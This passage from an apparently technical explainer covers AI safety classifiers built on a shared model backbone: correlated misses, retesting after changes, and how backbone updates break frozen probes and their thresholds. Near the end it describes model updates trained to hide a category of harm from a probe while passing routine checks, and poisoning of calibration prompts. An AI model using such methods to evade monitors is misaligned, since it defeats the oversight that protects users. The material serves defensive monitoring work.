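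For the 1,000-token exchange, GLiGuard needs roughly 0.6 trillion operations, plus a little for the labels. This is about as much as five ladder side networks need, and GLiGuard doesn't require access to the chat model. Its average F1 on five prompt benchmarks was 87.7%, compared with 89.4% for the best of six competing models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Zaratiana and colleagues also report up to 16 times the throughput of those larger models.

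GLiGuard is less flexible than Shieldstral. Its developers describe an operator choosing from the tasks and labels it supports. A new label may not work well if it differs much from those in the training data. Neither study compares a policy reader with separate adapters trained on the same backbone and data, so the accuracy an operator gives up for this flexibility is unknown.

### What needs retesting after a change

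Policies change often, and the designs differ in how many classifiers an operator has to test again.

| Design | How to change one of five policies | Classifiers to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Five LoRA adapters | Retrain one adapter and its head | one |
| One adapter with five heads | Retrain the adapter and all heads | five |
| The same, with the adapter now frozen | Retrain one head | one |
| Policy reader with one question per pass, like Shieldstral | Rewrite one question | one |
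| Policy reader with all labels in one pass, like GLiGuard | Rewrite one label | all |

Retraining a shared adapter changes the activations that all five heads read, so a change to the fraud policy can alter the self-harm scores. Freezing the adapter and retraining only the fraud head avoids this, but works only if the adapter's existing features can express the new policy. In GLiGuard, the labels attend to one another, so rewording one label can shift the others' scores even if no weights change.

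The operator has to measure the whole service's false alarm rate again even when only one classifier has changed. If any of five classifiers can block a request and each flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the service blocks between 0.1% and 0.5% of harmless requests, depending on how much the classifiers' false alarms overlap.

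## What classifiers on one backbone have in common when it fails or changes

Separate adapters let an operator retrain one classifier without changing the others, but all of them depend on the same backbone. If the backbone represents a text poorly, several classifiers can miss it at once, and a new version of the backbone can cause errors in all of them.

### When a second classifier helps

Suppose an operator checks every prompt with two classifiers for dangerous requests and blocks it if either one flags it. A harmful prompt then gets through only if both classifiers miss it. If each misses 10% of harmful prompts, and a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, their errors are independent and 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful prompts get through. If they miss exactly the same prompts, 10% get through, and the second classifier catches nothing that the first one misses.

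Most pairs lie somewhere in between. If each classifier misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by both, if each misses 10% | 1% | 3.25% | 5.5% | 7.75% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the share of harmful prompts that get through.

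Classifiers for different harms, such as fraud and self-harm, don't usually catch what the others miss. Sharing a backbone is still a danger for them because they may all become unreliable on the same kind of text, such as prompts in a language that the backbone processes poorly.

### Why a common backbone pushes errors together

Suppose a harmful text and a harmless one produce identical activations at the layer that two probes read. Each probe computes its score from those activations alone, so it gives both texts the same score whatever its weights are, and adding more probes on that layer wouldn't help. Real activations are rarely identical, but if the difference is faint, every probe on the layer has trouble telling the texts apart.

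Reading more layers makes this limit less strict. The lowest layers still contain nearly everything in the text, so a side network could in principle work out what the backbone missed. It would have only its own few weights to do this, however, and the small standalone classifier in the Apple study, which was about that size, did little better than chance at spotting errors in summaries. LoRA adapters can change the backbone's features, so two of them can differ more. But if adapters mostly amplify features the backbone already computes, as Hu and colleagues found on GPT-3, two adapters are likely to miss many of the same things.

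*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) compared LoRA adapters for seven versions of the image model CLIP. Adapters trained separately on the same backbone and task tended to change the weights in similar directions, which the paper attributes to their common starting gradient. Adapters for different backbones changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. But two backbones can store the same feature in different coordinates, so adapters with perpendicular weight changes can still make the same mistakes.

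Using different backbones doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that their errors were substantially correlated, especially among accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003%.

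These two studies concern exam-style questions, not safety classification. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that joint errors are a particular risk when models share algorithms, training data or a foundation model. Adapters on one backbone share a foundation model by design, and they often share algorithms and training data too. If two adapters learn from the same wrong labels, putting one of them on a different backbone may not prevent the shared mistake.

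### A probe and a standalone classifier catch different cases

The most direct evidence on safety classifiers comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Cunningham and colleagues combined a linear probe with standalone classifiers. The probe read all layers of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4. The standalone classifiers were a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and a fine-tuned model about a third of its size. The team set each of the three classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

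On its own, the probe stopped more harmful responses than the smaller standalone classifier and almost as many as the one based on Haiku. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than either alone. Averaging the two standalone classifiers took more compute and helped much less. The team chose the weights for each average on the test data, which inflates the results of every combination, but for the best pair equal weights did nearly as well.

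The probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the exchanges were also less similar than those of the two standalone classifiers. Adding the probe improved detection, so the probe must have picked up signs of harm that the Haiku classifier missed. The lower similarity alone would not show this, because it could also result from noisier probe scores.

The production system uses the probe twice. The probe scores every exchange, and if the score passes a low threshold, a Haiku classifier scores the exchange too. The system then makes its decision from

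0.55 · (probe's logit) + 0.45 · (Haiku classifier's logit)

In December 2025, the team ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means the verdicts don't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The table compares the system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

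| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One standalone classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two standalone classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

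The final version of the paper, which Cunningham and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, reports the saving as 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add roughly 1% to the compute that Claude Opus 4 uses.

The probe clearly reduced the compute the system needs, but the table doesn't show that it reduced false alarms. The system's refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% of Anthropic's first published system, but two of the systems without a probe had even lower rates. The evidence that the probe improved protection is also weak. The 198,000 attempts turned up one serious vulnerability. At the rate of the two standalone classifiers in sequence, they would have turned up 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

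Screening has a price, as in Anthropic's earlier two-stage tests: the Haiku classifier never sees a harmful exchange that the probe misses.

The probe and the Haiku classifier differ in backbone, in size and in how much of the model training changed, and any of these could explain why they catch different cases. Two adapters on one backbone would have much more in common, but the study didn't test such a pair. In Google's Gemini tests, Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by combining a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model prompted as a classifier. Two classifiers on the same weights can therefore complement each other, at least if they use the weights in very different ways, but two LoRA adapters trained alike may not. Evaluations such as Protect's, which report each adapter's accuracy separately, don't measure how often two adapters miss the same text.

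### What an update does to a frozen probe

Updating the backbone changes its activations, but the probes keep weights fitted to the old ones. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four tasks at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and measured how much worse they performed after 12 kinds of update.

Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and LoRA training on a quantized model did so in 54%. The area ended below 0.70 in about one in seven of the fine-tuned cases.

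The same updates affected the four tasks very differently. Across all updates, probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of cases, probes for harmful prompts in 36%, and probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from similar safe ones in only 8%. An operator therefore can't test one classifier after an update and assume the others are fine.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on these models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. He also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix that converts new activations into old ones. With this conversion, the old probes passed his test in all 111 cases that needed repair. The test was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of the lost area under the curve or got back above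 0.70, but on average the harmfulness and privacy probes returned to about their original level.

### How a threshold can fail while the ranking survives

An update can ruin a classifier's threshold without changing the area under the curve, which depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and the operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that the classifier flags 1% of them. An update then shifts every score by one standard deviation, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the scores rise, the classifier flags 9% of harmless prompts. If they fall, it flags only 0.04% of them but misses many more harmful ones.

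In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this effect in 16 updates between publicly released models. They set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the update. The table shows five of the results.

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected, before → after | Area under the ROC curve, before → after |
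|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model → chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B chat model → Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B chat model → Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is an average over many data splits. In the second row, detection halved. An operator who checked only the area under the curve would have noticed neither failure. A check based on Duan's criteria caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

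A better check is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and estimate the false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. This caught 92% of the damaged cases and raised a false alarm in 10% of the undamaged ones. The operator can repair the threshold by resetting it so that 1% of the stored prompts score above it. In nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels.

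The stored prompts must resemble live traffic, and the operator has to protect them. Shire and Kim found that tampering with 1% of them could raise the new threshold so far that the classifier flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

An operator who uses Duan's conversion of activations should also reset the classifier's threshold. When Shire and Kim tried similar conversions and kept the old threshold, the false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one fitting method and in 13 of 27 with another. Duan concluded that his conversion made further calibration unnecessary, but he judged it by the area under the curve, which does not depend on a threshold.

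### Why some probes survive better than others

Shire and Kim found almost no loss in ranking, while Duan found large losses after much smaller updates. Where the probes read the text may explain part of the difference. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens at the best layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation with probes that detect a text's authorship. These probes transferred between base models and their later versions with little loss when they read the text's own tokens, but only partly when they read the last position. Tsatsos's probes kept their ranking when he moved them from base models to their successors, but still had a problem with the threshold. Shire and Kim note that on some successors they flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful.

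Averaging over tokens may therefore make a probe more durable, but it failed on very long prompts in the Gemini tests.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use an activation's similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts, instead of the raw activation. These similarities depend less on how a particular model arranges its features. On the exam questions of MMLU, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an area of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, against 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was close to chance. Fine-tuning or quantizing the model also degraded these probes less than ordinary ones.

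### Moving LoRA adapters to a new version

If the new version has the same architecture, an operator can run the old LoRA adapters on it, but they may do worse. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and then changed the backbone with further pretraining. The old adapter scored lower on every changed backbone than on the original, though still higher than the backbone without an adapter.

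Their method starts the new adapter as a weighted sum of the old adapter and a compressed form of the change in the backbone. It chooses the weights by trying 20 pairs on a small validation set, then trains the new adapter, keeping it close to its starting point at first. On the classification task MNLI, this reached the target accuracy in 8 hours. Training from scratch took 71 hours, and continuing to train the old adapter took about four times as long as the method. The 8 hours may not include the search for the weights, which took 76 minutes on MMLU. None of the tasks was safety classification, and the team updated the backbone using rank-64 adapters, so a real new release could change it much more.

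Sometimes the old adapter needs only a different strength. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, built an adapter that makes a chat model answer more safely. They reused it on further fine-tuned versions of the model, adjusting a single number per selected layer. The share of harmful answers fell by about 11 percentage points on average, with little change in accuracy on other tasks. A safety classifier may tolerate less error, because a small shift in its scores can move many harmless prompts across the threshold.

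An old adapter may not fit a new generation of models. In one upgrade that *Heirloom* (2026) describes, the new model has fewer layers, most of them with a different kind of attention, and it splits text into different tokens. *Heirloom* proposes training the new adapter on the old adapted model's outputs, so the developer needs no stored labels. A safety classifier trained this way could repeat the old one's mistakes. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) instead converts the adapter's matrices to fit a different model, without data or training, though the operator would still have to test the result.

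For a company with a handful of classifiers, testing can take more effort than retraining. Xu and colleagues assume that retraining takes about four hours on one A100 per adapter, which comes to 8,000 hours for 2,000 adapters but only 20 for five. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within about 10% of its true value, an operator needs roughly 100 false alarms, and therefore about 100,000 harmless prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the uncertainty is about a third of the rate. All five classifiers can use the same harmless prompts, but each needs its own labelled examples of harm.

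### Following the guarded model or keeping a fixed backbone

An operator can avoid much of this work by giving the classifiers their own backbone and leaving it unchanged when the guarded model changes.

| | Backbone is the guarded model | Separate backbone, kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | very little with probes or side networks | a full pass through the backbone |
| After a new release of the guarded model | refit adapters, reset thresholds, retest every classifier | retest on the new model's responses |
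| Ability to understand the text | keeps pace with the guarded model | falls behind as the guarded model improves |
| Timing of changes | set by the guarded model's releases | chosen by the operator |

Classifiers on a fixed backbone still need testing when the chat model changes. A new chat model may write in a different style or answer questions that the old one refused, so the classifiers receive responses unlike those in their training data. The new model may also be able to interpret requests that the older backbone can't, and these may get past all the classifiers. When the backbone falls too far behind the chat model, the operator can replace it and run the old and new classifiers side by side until the new ones pass their tests.

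Anthropic's production system combines the two arrangements, with a probe on the guarded model and a separate Haiku classifier. The probe reads the guarded model's activations, so the production version was built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the one in the earlier experiments was built for Claude Sonnet 4. The Haiku classifier doesn't depend on either model's activations. If a new release of the guarded model left the probe temporarily unusable, an operator with such a system could send all traffic to the Haiku classifier, which would then handle about 18 times its usual load.

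### Faults that every classifier inherits

Classifiers can also inherit faults from the backbone's training. If the backbone represents a dialect much as it represents insults, several classifiers may flag harmless messages in that dialect. A developer can correct this with labelled examples as long as the backbone's activations still differ between the harmless messages and insults. The developer may have to make the correction five times for five separate adapters, but perhaps only once for one adapter with five heads.

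Deliberate tampering is harder to notice. Shire and Kim trained altered updates of Mistral-7B to hide one category of harm from a frozen probe while keeping the model's behavior otherwise almost normal. Detection dropped in one of the three categories they targeted, in three of five training runs. Neither the check on the area under the curve nor the estimate from harmless prompts revealed the drop, because neither is broken down by category of harm.

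A private list of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category did reveal the drop. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the results, and they did not test it against anyone who knew of it. With 47 prompts, one changed verdict moves the measured detection rate by 2 points, so a list of that size can catch only large losses. The operator also has to collect a list for every category and keep it secret. A second classifier on another developer's backbone adds protection, since one tampered release wouldn't affect both, but it requires another pass.

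### What an operator can do without access

A company that uses a chat model through an API usually can't access the model's weights or activations, so it can't fit a probe to the model, convert activations after an update, or inspect a new version before its customers use it. It can instead build its classifiers on a separate open model.

The company still depends on the provider's schedule. If the provider changes the chat model without notice, the company's own classifiers stay the same, but the responses they check may differ. A sudden change in the share of responses flagged may be the company's first sign that it needs to retest the classifiers.
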